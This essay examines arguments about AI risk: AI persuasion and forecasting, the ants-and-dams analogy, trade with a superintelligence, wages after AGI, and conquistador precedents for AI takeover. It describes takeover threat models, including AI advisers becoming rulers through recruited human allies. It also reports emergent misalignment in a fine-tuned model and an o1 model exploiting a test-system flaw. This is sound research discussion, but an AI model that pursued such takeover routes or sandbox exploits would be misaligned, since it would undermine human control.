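This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the slowness of human thought is irrelevant in most areas. It doesn't contradict their prediction, because nobody in these conversations had to act against their own interests. A further experiment came closer to testing the prediction by letting people donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to such tests in 2025, because people often give to charity willingly.

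When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. A short-lived effect might be enough to get a technician to open a network connection, but a technician whose job is to refuse is very different from a paid volunteer with an opinion about policy.

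### AI in forecasting tournaments

AI forecasting has improved quickly. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), a platform where people compete to predict events, reported that humans were still ahead and projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the professionals also beat the bots in a tournament that ran from January to April. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI had probably matched "superforecasters", the most accurate human forecasters, on a regularly updated set of questions. On 5 September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and Hindustan Times reports that other AIs came second and fifth.

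The win surprised forecasters. Metaculus users had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning that Cup, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an article by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten. But each Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. Of the ten best humans in the spring, only two were in the top ten partway through the summer.

Rankings can also make bots look better than they are, because many human entrants answer only a few questions. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a forum post, gives the example of a bot that came 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring Cup, but also 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

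*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the two critics on LessWrong, treats both of their predictions as already false or soon to be. This is premature for forecasting, because the critics predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, and matching superforecasters doesn't contradict that. A forecaster who works with Preseen, one of the AI firms in the Cup, is also cautious in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), comparing the recent tournaments to exhibition matches, although he now considers AI close to human level.

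He thinks AI's main advantage is that it can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Extra information like this can reduce error that seems unavoidable. Alexander suggests waiting to see whether AI levels off near the best humans, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, or keeps improving. He thinks this should be clear within about two years.

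Better forecasts don't bring unlimited power. One of Preseen's founders used AI to turn $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. When Alexander asked the founder whether he could repeat that growth, he said no, because his AI had already taken the easy profits and competitors with similar systems had arrived. Stockfish can keep beating the same beginner in the same way, but a trader's best opportunities disappear as people use them.

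Planning also requires conditional forecasts, which these tournaments mostly don't test. To choose between two actions, a planner has to predict what would follow from each. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters at conditional forecasting.

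## What does humanity's treatment of ants show?

An AI could be better than people at chess, persuasion and forecasting without harming anyone. Whether it would harm them depends on its motives, and the ant comparison is meant to support a claim about those motives.

In Hawking's version, a hydroelectric dam floods an anthill. In his TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris added that people sometimes take pains not to harm ants and step over them on the pavement. But when ants seriously conflict with a human goal, such as putting up a building, "we annihilate them without a qualm". Davey (2016), in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, contrasts this picture with the armies of malicious robots familiar from films.

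Yudkowsky (2008) made the point without ants in his chapter on global risk. He wrote that an AI may neither hate you nor love you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something ...". In the list of premises that Caplan published, Yudkowsky called leaving people alive an opportunity cost, meaning that the AI would give up whatever else it could have made from them. His argument treats humans as raw material as well as an obstacle, which is all the ants are in Hawking's analogy.

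### Which premise does the work?

The versions share an argument with three premises:

1. A powerful agent has large projects.
2. The projects use something that a weaker party needs, such as land, energy or the matter in its members' bodies.
3. The agent gives the weaker party's welfare little or no weight.

So the agent's projects will harm the weaker party, even though the agent has no wish to hurt it.

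A simple model shows how much depends on the third premise. Suppose a project would do harm H to the weaker party, and the agent could avoid the harm by changing its plans at a cost c. If w is the weight that the agent gives to the weaker party's welfare, it will change its plans when

wH > c.

If H is 1,000,000 and c is 1,000, any weight w above 0.001 is enough to protect the weaker party. If w is zero, the agent won't change its plans, however easy the change would be.

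Greater intelligence can affect the other quantities. A better engineer may find a cheaper site for the dam, which lowers c, or build a bigger dam, which raises H. But engineering skill doesn't determine w.

AIs that are not automatically nice are not necessarily indifferent. The forum post *A Primer On Risks From AI* gives a reason to expect indifference. Humans acquired altruism and compassion over millions of years of competition with one another, and a designed mind would have no such history. A biologist who wrote to Hawking drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same difference, arguing that living things compete for resources because natural selection favoured those that reproduced, so an AI might have no interest in taking over anything.

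In the answers that Tegmark reproduced, Hawking agreed that a designed AI could in principle have any goals. He then appealed to instrumental convergence, citing the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. That argument supports the second premise, since people need many of the resources that an AI would seek, but not the third, because an AI that cared about people would also find resources useful.

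Harris made the stronger claim that "the slightest divergence" between a machine's goals and ours could destroy us. The building site example doesn't support this, because a builder's goals have almost nothing in common with those of ants, and the builder gives the ants' interests almost no weight. A machine that shared most human values might still do terrible harm, for instance by protecting people's health at the expense of their freedom, but showing this would take a separate argument.

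### How have ants fared?

Ants as a group are doing much better than the ants in Hawking's example. *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues, 2022) estimates that about 20 quadrillion ants are alive at any time, give or take 5 quadrillion. They contain about 12 million tonnes of carbon, which is more than all wild birds and mammals combined and about a fifth as much as humanity.

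The researchers combined 489 earlier studies. For ants on the ground, they used counts per square metre of leaf litter to find the average density in each type of habitat, then multiplied it by the habitat's area. They then added estimates for ants in trees and for workers that stay in the nest. Fayle and Klimes (2022), in *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*, calculate that the total comes to 2.5 million ants per person. They think the true number is probably higher, since the count leaves out ants that live underground. But they also note that the estimate could be too high, because people have modified 55% of the world's ice-free land and ant researchers have probably spent more time in less disturbed places.

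Some ants do well around people. Ships and trade goods have carried the ghost ant, *Tapinoma melanocephalum*, through much of the tropics and into heated buildings elsewhere. People have also tried and failed to get rid of ants. Starting in 1957, the US government spent about two decades attacking imported fire ants with insecticide, much of it dropped from aircraft, but the ants still live across the southern states.

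A single count can't show whether ants are becoming rarer. Schultheiss and colleagues cite a growing number of local studies that found alarming declines in insects, as well as one paper that disagrees. *Earth harbours 20,000,000,000,000,000 ants (2022)*, an article about their work for general readers, states that insect numbers are falling globally because of habitat destruction, chemicals, invasive species and climate change. But Fayle and Klimes say that global changes in the abundance of insects and their relatives remain poorly understood.

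Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, estimated the dry weight of all land arthropods, which include insects, spiders and mites, at about 300 million tonnes. That is close to the weight of humanity and its livestock, but the uncertainty ranges from 100 to 500 million tonnes. Comparing two estimates this rough from different times could easily miss a decline of a third.

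### A real dam

The Balbina Dam in the Brazilian Amazon is a close counterpart to Hawking's hydroelectric project. In the late 1980s its reservoir flooded about 3,100 square kilometres of forest and turned the hilltops into more than 3,500 islands. *Effects of Dam-Induced Landscape Fragmentation on Amazonian Ant–Plant Mutualistic Networks* (Emer, Venticinque and Fonseca, 2013) examines how the flooding affected ants that nest inside particular plants and defend them in return.

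Two decades after the flooding, researchers searched one plot on each of 20 islands, five plots near the lake's edge and six in undisturbed forest. They found 15 species of these specialist ants in the forest but only seven of those on the islands, despite searching more than three times as many plots there. About 34% of the host plants on the islands had no ants, compared with 18% in the forest. Eight species of less specialized ants had moved into island plants but did not give them the usual protection.

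Leafcutter ants fared less consistently. Palmeirim, Benchimol and colleagues (2021), in *Drivers of leafcutter ant populations and their inter-trophic relationships*, surveyed 34 of the islands and three areas of continuous forest. Smaller islands were less likely to have leafcutters, but where the ants were present, their colonies were closer together. The researchers think this is because small islands have more gaps in the canopy and more of the fast-growing trees whose leaves the ants prefer. Jaguars, pumas and other wild cats were scarce or absent on small islands, while armadillos flourished.

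So even a single dam doesn't affect all ants alike. The ants under the water died, the specialists lost much of their habitat and some leafcutters gained. The survivors did well or badly depending on whether the new landscape still supplied what they needed. That dependence should worry people more than the global ant count does. Humans live in far more places than a specialist ant, but they are large, breed slowly and depend on crops, so they have less in common with ants than with the bigger animals at Balbina. *Widespread Forest Vertebrate Extinctions Induced by a Mega Hydroelectric Dam* reports that many of these animals did badly on the islands.

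### What scale of activity would cause extinction?

These losses were local, since many species that disappeared from the islands survived in the surrounding forest. The flooded forest covered only about 1/40,000 of the world's ice-free land. A project can drive a species extinct only if it reaches everywhere the species can live, or removes something the species needs from all of those places.

Ecologists often estimate losses from the relationship between a habitat's area and the number of species it holds. If the area shrinks from A₀ to A₁, the share of species that eventually remains is roughly

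(A₁/A₀)^z,

where z is often about 0.25. Losing half the habitat then leaves 84% of the species, and losing 90% leaves 56%. The formula is crude because it ignores the condition of the remaining land and how scattered it is. It still shows that many species can die out long before their whole habitat is gone. Those with small ranges usually go first, and humans, who live on every continent, would be among the last.

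Writers who expect human extinction therefore imagine projects far larger than a dam. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter describes an AI that could rearrange the matter of the solar system using molecular nanotechnology, hypothetical machinery for building things atom by atom. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, argues that AIs might harness all available energy, and that people would be unlikely to survive if other uses of that energy served the AIs' goals better than supporting human life.

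An industry could kill nearly everyone at a smaller scale than either example suggests. Covering most farmland would be enough, as would heating the planet by a few tens of degrees. An industry that began at the size of Balbina's flooded forest and doubled every year would cover all ice-free land in a little over 15 years. If it doubled every 20 years, it would take about three centuries, which would give people much longer to react.

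The anthill analogy can't show that an AI's projects would grow like this. Omohundro's argument gives a reason to expect an AI to want more resources, but an AI with a modest goal might find that the drawbacks of expanding outweighed the benefits. The argument for extinction through indifference therefore needs a stronger version of the second premise, in which the projects take something everyone needs rather than something only some people need.

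### People are not in the position of ants

The most important difference between the cases is that people, unlike ants, create the more powerful party. Developers try to make w large, for example by rewarding answers that are helpful and avoid harm. If they succeed, the third premise is false and the argument fails.

AI systems also learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which describes in detail what people want, what hurts them and why they object to it. Ants leave no such record, so an engineer who wants to know what is good for them has to learn it by observing them. Access to these descriptions makes an AI system less likely to harm people through ignorance.

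Knowing about ants doesn't mean caring about them, though, as another Brazilian dam illustrates. At Santo Antônio on the Madeira River, researchers surveyed ants before and after the reservoir filled. *Dataset of long-term monitoring of ground-dwelling ants* (Fernandes and de Souza, 2018) lists 324 species or provisional species from more than 46,000 ants collected over four years. The people responsible for the dam could have known a great deal about the local ants, but they still filled the reservoir.

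Humans design AI, whereas ants did not design humans. The main reply to this disanalogy is that training may not produce the concern for people that developers intend. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to those questions. The experiment shows that training for one narrow task can change a model's apparent attitude to people in ways nobody requested, though it tested only what the model wrote, not what it would do with power.

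This reply doesn't establish the third premise either, because it shows only that developers can't take concern for granted, not that a superintelligence would have none. The difference in origin leaves w uncertain, and evidence about how training works will reduce that uncertainty more than further facts about ants.

People can also object, organize, switch machines off and make agreements. This changes the calculation even for an AI that cares nothing about them. If r is the cost that people's resistance would impose on the AI, it has reason to change its plans when

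wH + r > c.

The value of r is close to zero for ants facing an engineer but large for people facing today's AI systems, because people control the computers and the electricity. Whether it would stay large against a superintelligence depends on the capability claim. Whether people would have anything worth offering a superintelligence in an agreement is a question about trade.

Finally, some people do care about insects and other small creatures. They carry spiders and beetles outdoors, and Jain monks sweep the ground before them to avoid treading on any. This is direct evidence that a large gap in intelligence doesn't force the stronger party to be indifferent. But most people's concern for ants resembles the kind Harris described. They will take a longer step to avoid ants on the pavement, but they won't cancel a construction project to spare them.

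### Survival on sufferance

The analogy can also suggest a future in which people survive because a superintelligence has no reason to remove them, or chooses to leave them some space. Ants survive in human cities in roughly this way. No law protects most of their nests, and people destroy them when they want to use the ground.

After the flooding at Balbina, Brazil created a reserve of nearly 940,000 hectares, about twice the area of the reservoir, to offset the loss of forest. The specialist ants in the reserve's undisturbed forest still have their host plants. The ants had no part in the decision that protects them and could do nothing if a later government reversed it.

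If a superintelligence left people only the land it didn't need, that land might be too small to sustain them, even if it never did anything to them directly. *A dam built in the Amazon created thousands of forest islands*, published in The Conversation, examines 608 species on 22 of the islands formed by the Balbina dam and concludes that the islands were too small to sustain most species.

Ants also survive partly because humans cannot exterminate them, as the campaign against fire ants showed. A superintelligence might be much better at exterminating people than people are at exterminating ants, in which case human survival would depend more heavily on its goals.

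## Would a superintelligence trade with people?

If people survive only because a superintelligence leaves them alone, they have no leverage over it. Trading with it would make them safer, because it would then lose something if they died. Katja Grace (2023), of AI Impacts, describes "We don't trade with ants" as a common reply to the suggestion that advanced AI might trade with people instead of killing them.

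The answer implies that ants have nothing people want, and that people could take anything they did want. Grace thinks this is wrong. Ants could clean pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, chase other insects off crops, dig tunnels, carry glue into cracks and check inside walls for smoke. They could also leave a house so that its owner didn't have to kill them. People can't get most of these services by force, because destroying a colony would give them some dirt and a few crumbs but not the ants' work.

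Ants would also be cheap. Grace estimates that a million of them eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, and that $5 of sugar a day would tempt them away from foraging. She guesses that such a colony could clear the crumbs from a small cafeteria's floor every day, based on how long meat ants take to strip a small carcass. Her figures are rough, but a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour, so even at six times the price, the ants would cost less per day than one hour of human cleaning.

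She argues that people can't trade with ants because they can't tell ants what they want or that they would pay for it. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise they made five minutes earlier. AI systems can already talk with people, so the main obstacle to trading with ants wouldn't apply to trade between people and a superintelligence. A useful agreement can be very simple, even if a superintelligence might have ideas that no human could follow. Ants wouldn't have to understand architecture to accept honey in return for leaving the kitchen.

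Grace concedes that ants can do many things that people can't, whereas people may eventually have no skill that AI lacks. People would then be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to people. Being able to communicate with AI might not protect people either. The forum post *Comparative advantage and AI* includes the objection that people might exterminate mosquitoes even if they could negotiate with them, because killing them could take less time and fewer resources.

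### Gains from trade when one side is better at everything

Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at every task. The economist David Ricardo explained this in the nineteenth century with the principle of comparative advantage, under which each party specializes in the work for which it gives up the least other work. Suppose an AI running on one machine and a person can both design parts and inspect buildings. If the AI gives up fewer inspections than the person would for each part designed, both can gain when the AI designs parts and the person inspects buildings.

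| | Designs per hour | Inspections per hour | Designs given up per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

Suppose they agree that the AI will give the person two designs per inspection. The person spends an hour on two inspections and receives four designs, instead of the one they could have made alone. The AI would have needed six minutes to do the same inspections. It can make ten designs in that time, so after giving the person four, it is six designs better off. Although the AI inspects buildings ten times faster than the person, its time is worth more when it designs parts.

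Comparative advantage shows who should do which task, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone earns enough to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, another forum post, points out that about 20% of people in Africa are undernourished, although comparative advantage applies to them too.

### When taking pays more than trading

The example leaves out what the person consumes. The land that grows their food could hold solar panels and computers instead. Let T be the AI's gain from trading with the person, R what it could produce with the resources that keep the person alive, and C the cost of seizing them, all measured per hour of the person's work. Taking the resources pays more than trading when

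R − C > T.

If those resources could run one more machine for an hour, R is 100 designs, while T is only 6. The AI does better by taking the resources than by trading, unless taking them reduces its output by more than 94 designs an hour. Forcing the person to work for nothing would make little difference, because their work saves the AI only ten designs.

A one-time loss to the AI protects people less. If seizing the resources meant giving up 94,000 designs, the AI would make up the loss in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* similarly argues that an AI with a very long future might rebel even at poor odds because it would have so much to gain. Comparative advantage would give the AI a reason to trade if guarantees already protected people, but it would add no security without them. Countries differ because hardly any country is better than another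 at everything, and an invasion damages the population and infrastructure that make up much of what the invader wants.

Ricardo's argument also assumes that both sides can refuse to trade. In his example, England and Portugal exchange cloth and wine, and each does at least as well as it would alone. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* describes a case in which England conquers Portugal. England would still have a reason to assign work efficiently, but it could decide how much the Portuguese received.

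### What happened to working horses?

Horses are a useful test case because cheaper machines did replace them. As engines and tractors spread, farmers needed fewer draft horses, and owners sold many for slaughter. Marginal Revolution's *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* (2012) asked where the theory goes wrong in their case. According to *On comparative advantage and AGI*, the number of horses has fallen by 40% worldwide since 1890, and by 90% in Europe.

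The theory doesn't rule this out. Horses could still pull ploughs after tractors arrived, but their work was often worth less than their feed and stabling. They also owned nothing and couldn't leave, so their owners decided what happened to them.

The first of these causes could affect people too. The second is less likely to affect them while human laws hold, because people own property, vote and support one another. *AGI will not make labor worthless* relies partly on this difference, arguing that people will control the wealth AI creates. It also argues that people can specialize because they and AI have different strengths. That is plausible for today's systems but less so for a superintelligence.

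### Economists on wages after AGI

Economists have recently modelled what would happen to wages if AI could do all human work, a level often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the model from Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025), a worker's wage can't stay above the value of the computing power needed to replace them. If replacing an hour of an accountant's work takes computing power that could otherwise produce $40 of output, the accountant can earn at most about $40 an hour. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin suggest reading the model as a formal version of the argument that AI would trade with people as people might trade with ants.

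Wages stay above zero in this model but become a tiny share of total income. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second. Even at the higher figure, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10²⁷. If the world's computers could perform 10³⁰, workers would receive less than 1% of total income.

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group wouldn't earn less than before AGI, because some of them could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. This assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. He acknowledges that the argument fails if land or energy is scarce too, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He expects the damage to be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of both.

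Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* is more pessimistic about land and energy. It uses the equation

Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1,

where Y is output, A the level of technology, L labour (including AI labour), K capital and W land. If labour and capital both grow n times while land stays fixed, wages are multiplied by n⁻ᶜ. With c = 0.1 and a thousandfold increase, they halve unless better technology doubles productivity. Technology might improve fast enough for many years, but not for ever, since physics limits how productive it can become.

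In an economy without AI, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers starve and labour becomes scarce again. This floor would disappear if AI workers needed less energy than people do. Epoch AI's article puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are the author's guesses and don't follow from the equation.

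Forecasts for the next few years are much milder. In the most extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, wages for cognitive work in 2030 are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other jobs grow faster.

Low wages needn't make people poor if they have other income. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to become much better off even as their wages collapse, because they will also earn money from investments. They were writing for Mechanize, a company with a commercial interest in automation. People without investments would depend on governments or charity.

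The economist Noah Smith accepts that the owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford food, but he expects governments to prevent this with taxes or limits on AI's energy use. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* quotes Smith and argues that this is no longer an argument from comparative advantage. That seems right, since Smith is relying on government rather than trade to protect people.

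### Yudkowsky on sunlight

A government can tax or limit AI only while AI systems and their owners obey it. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky considered superintelligences that don't have to obey governments. He was answering people who think such AIs would leave Earth alone because the solar system has plenty of other resources.

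He imagines the AIs surrounding the Sun with a Dyson shell, a hypothetical structure that would capture all its light. Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of that light, so the AIs would give up only that fraction by leaving a gap for Earth. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but this doesn't mean he will.

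The stranger also couldn't expect to sell him a cookie for $77, even if it were worth that much to him, because he could buy one for less elsewhere. To trade for their sunlight, people would have to use it to make something the AIs valued more than anything the AIs could make with the same light. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if people could do that. He accepts the theory of comparative advantage, and works through an example with hot dogs and buns, but he points out that the theory assumes both sides go on existing.

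His argument about trade is sound, but it doesn't show that an AI would want all the sunlight. He expects this because companies profit from AI that keeps working at hard problems. In one security test, OpenAI's o1 model was asked to break into a program, but the program had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system and used it to start a new copy of the program that output the answer. This is good evidence that the model persists at an assigned task, but wanting all the Sun's energy goes far beyond that.

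### Why an AI might leave people their share

Readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected to his example. One estimated that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, which is more than a million times $77. Another thought people would be asking to keep something they already had, which is easier to grant than a gift. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued that superintelligences might care about people a little. That could be enough if sparing people takes almost no resources.

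Keeping people alive may not always take so few resources. While an AI's industry is still confined to Earth, the farmland people need is a large share of the available land. One reader pointed out that an AI might care about people a little, but not enough to save them. If it were dismantling the planet, it might be willing to pay a dollar to keep someone alive but not to build them a new home in space. An AI could also care about a distorted version of human welfare and keep people as pets.

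Even an AI that doesn't care about people might prefer a deal to a war. Suppose that people and an AI are dividing resources worth 100, and that the AI has a 90% chance of winning a war but would lose 5 in the fighting either way. It can expect 85 from fighting, so it should accept any settlement that gives it more, and people could keep almost 15. If its chance of winning later rises to 99.9% and its loss from fighting falls to 0.1, people could keep no more than 0.2.

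Trade might last only while the AI was weak. People could try to secure a permanent share early, when they had more to bargain with. But the AI would have to keep its promise once nobody could enforce it, and people would need a way to tell beforehand whether it was lying.

If there were many AIs, they might enforce such promises on one another. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AIs legal rights, including ownership of their own weights and the computers they run on, and argues that they would keep to the arrangement partly because it would protect them from each other. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that an AI that killed its creators would look untrustworthy to other superintelligences. Another replied that superintelligences might regard people as a kind of rock, unable to negotiate, in which case killing them wouldn't count as breaking a deal. AIs could also agree to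 respect each other's property without respecting anyone else's. That would be harder if they relied on the same courts and property records as people, because ignoring human claims might cast doubt on their own.

Property rights might not protect people even if every AI respected them. One reader asked how people could respect the property of dogs, who could easily be cheated out of everything they owned. People dealing with a superintelligence might likewise sign away their land in legal sales. The reader suggested a universal basic income, so that bad bargains would not ruin anyone permanently.

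## What do the Spanish and Portuguese conquests show?

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) doubts that an AI would need to be stronger than everyone else combined before it could take over. He points out that in the early sixteenth century, small groups of Spaniards and Portuguese took control of regions with far larger populations, although he considers their technology only moderately better. If an AI did need that much strength, people would have more time to bargain with it or stop it.

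He concludes that a small force can occasionally do this quickly, even if it starts with a tiny share of the region's resources, knows little about the place and quarrels internally. He therefore finds an AI takeover in "mildly favorable circumstances" less implausible than many people do. He based the essay on Wikipedia articles and warned readers that he was not a historian.

### Three small forces

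The figures in this table are the ones Kokotajlo gives.

| | Cortés in Mexico | Pizarro in Peru | Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1519–1521 | 1532–1572 | 1506–1513 |
| European force | about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons at first; about 1,000 men at the end | 168 men at first | usually about 1,000 men |
| Opponents | the Aztec empire, with several million people | the Inca empire, which was much bigger | rich trading states, some with more cannons than he had |
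| Local allies | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors at the final siege | some of the Inca generals | local forces in many of his battles |
| Outcome | Spanish rule over the Aztec empire | Spanish rule, after decades of revolts | Portuguese control of important ports |

Cortés landed in defiance of the governor of Cuba. He fought some of the peoples he met on his way inland, allied with others and entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, as a guest. There he took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and ruled through him for several months. The governor sent a force about twice the size of his to arrest him, but Cortés beat it in a surprise attack and recruited the survivors. Meanwhile the men he had left in the capital massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city's people revolted. The Spaniards fought their way out in mid-1520 with heavy losses. They came back the next year with a huge allied army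 and 13 small warships for the lake around the city, and the city fell in August 1521.

Pizarro reached the Inca emperor, Atahualpa, just after Atahualpa had defeated his brother in a civil war. Atahualpa agreed to meet the Spaniards, who ambushed him, killed his attendants and took him hostage. For months, Inca commanders obeyed the orders he gave as a prisoner. Pizarro then had him killed, allied with some of the Inca generals and took Cuzco, the capital. Manco Inca, Pizarro's puppet emperor, later escaped and led a revolt that destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but couldn't retake Cuzco. The Spaniards also fought each other in a civil war, and they didn't have complete control until 1572.

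Albuquerque and the king of Portugal planned to seize the ports that controlled the Indian Ocean's trade and shut everyone else out, rather than conquer whole empires. They made this plan only eight years after Portuguese ships first sailed round Africa into the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque completed it by 1513. That is generous, because Albuquerque's attack on Aden, the port that guards the entrance to the Red Sea, failed that year.

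### Who did the fighting?

The most important correction from historians is that most of the winning side was Indigenous. At the siege of Tenochtitlan, about 1,000 Spaniards fought beside at least 80,000 Indigenous warriors. The belief that a handful of Spaniards won by themselves is one of the myths in the historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*.

The local peoples were hostile to one another before the Spaniards arrived, and they wanted allies against the strongest power in the region. Tlaxcala, which supplied many of the warriors, was an old enemy of the Aztecs, and its leaders had good reason to think they were using Cortés. According to *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, a forum post, the Tlaxcalans received in return exemptions from tribute and the right to bear arms under Spanish rule.

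Kokotajlo accepts all this and builds his argument on it. In his talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that "military takeover is a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings new allies, who help win the next one. Growing from 500 men to 200,000 takes fewer than nine doublings. One reader of the talk compared this to an epidemic. If a force is just good enough to grow after each fight, the size of its conquest depends mainly on how many people it can recruit, and a bigger advantage adds little.

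The conquerors' local allies make the conquests less astonishing as military feats, but they also suggest how an AI without an army might get one. Kokotajlo imagines a war between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers. That group wins, and by the end the advisers have become its real rulers, using the humans who obey them to suppress those who don't.

This kind of growth has limits. Another reader asked why nobody has ever conquered the world if each conquest makes the next one easier. Someone replied that large premodern empires rarely grew far beyond about 60 million people, and that the Mongol empire, which reached about 110 million, split up within a generation. Kokotajlo agreed that distance, language and weakening loyalty make a larger empire harder to hold. Whether an AI would have the same trouble depends on how well its copies could communicate and stay loyal to one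 another, and the conquests provide no evidence about that.

### How much did smallpox do?

Many readers objected that disease, rather than skill or technology, had brought down the American empires. Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Life after work*, argued this most forcefully. The peoples of the Americas had no immunity to smallpox, measles and other diseases from Europe, and some estimates put the eventual death toll at 90% of the population or more. Africans had immunity to many of these diseases, and Europeans conquered most of Africa only in the late nineteenth century, when quinine protected them from malaria.

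Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success, and that a conquest can be surprising even after an epidemic. If 500 invaders face an empire of 5 million, they are outnumbered 10,000 to one. An epidemic that kills 90% of the empire's people still leaves the invaders outnumbered 1,000 to one, so their victory remains surprising. He also thought the African example supported his case. If malaria kept European armies out, they could hardly use their military advantage there, so it hadn't failed.

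Barnett answered that losing 90% of its people also disrupts how a society functions, because its commanders are dead, nobody is bringing in the harvest, and the survivors are sick or nursing relatives. This is a good objection to the calculation, but most of those deaths came later, in repeated epidemics over many decades. Kokotajlo recalled that about half the population had died by the time of the conquests.

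After writing the essay, Kokotajlo read William Prescott's nineteenth-century histories of the two conquests and scored the guesses he had made beforehand. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, he notes that Cortés had controlled Mexico for months before smallpox arrived, and that the disease ravaged Tlaxcala too. He concludes that Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of winning without smallpox, and possibly more than 50%.

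The same dates can also support the view that disease helped the Spaniards win. The Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan before the epidemic reached the city, and the Spaniards took it only afterwards. But the Spaniards also had a far larger army the second time, so these two battles don't show how much the disease contributed. Disease probably mattered even more after the war. The Spaniards were mostly immune and their allies weren't, which may be why the allies couldn't resist when the Spaniards later dominated them too.

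Albuquerque had no epidemic to help him, but he took ports, which his ships could supply by sea, and left the inland empires alone. So none of the three cases shows a small force conquering a large inland empire without an epidemic. Kokotajlo pointed to the battle of Plassey in 1757, where the British East India Company beat a much larger army and won its first big territory in India. That is a closer example, although Barnett thought the British had a much larger technological lead by then.

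Kokotajlo also proposed a test of whether disease was the main reason the conquests succeeded. If it was, small groups of outsiders should have seized European kingdoms in the turmoil of the Black Death, which killed a large part of Europe's population in the fourteenth century. He predicted that this mostly hadn't happened, but he hadn't checked. Even if he is right, the test is imperfect, because the plague killed would-be invaders as readily as defenders.

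The role of disease makes the American conquests weaker evidence of what skill and modest technology can achieve. It also points to a different danger, since an AI able to design a pandemic might not need diplomatic skill. Barnett thought this was the lesson to draw. That argument would depend on evidence about biology, not on Cortés's strategy.

### A divided empire and a captured ruler

The Inca civil war seems to have begun with the same epidemics. Disease killed the emperor Huayna Capac in about 1526 and then his chosen heir, and two of his other sons fought for the throne. Pizarro arrived as the war was ending.

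In response to the objections about disease, Kokotajlo added a condition to *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, the forum version of his essay, saying that small forces can take over "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". He withdrew it after reading what he called three giant history books. He should probably have kept it, at least for Peru. The condition weakens his argument only slightly, because civil wars and bitter rivalries are common, and an AI that could wait could choose its moment. It would also make the phrase "mildly favorable circumstances" more specific.

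Both empires were also vulnerable because they had a single ruler whom people obeyed even when he was a prisoner. One critic of the essay observed that the Spaniards did much worse against the Maya, who lived in many separate states and had no emperor to kidnap. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697. Humanity today is more like the Maya in this respect, since no one person can order every government to stand down, but that also makes it harder for people to act together against a common enemy.

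### When was the conquest over?

Kokotajlo writes of Cortés, "Two years later, he ruled the place." Restall calls the idea of a swift and complete conquest a myth. For years, the Spaniards depended on local nobles, didn't speak the languages and collected tribute through the system the Aztecs had built. One commenter on Kokotajlo's talk said the last Indigenous rebellion in Mexico ended in 1933.

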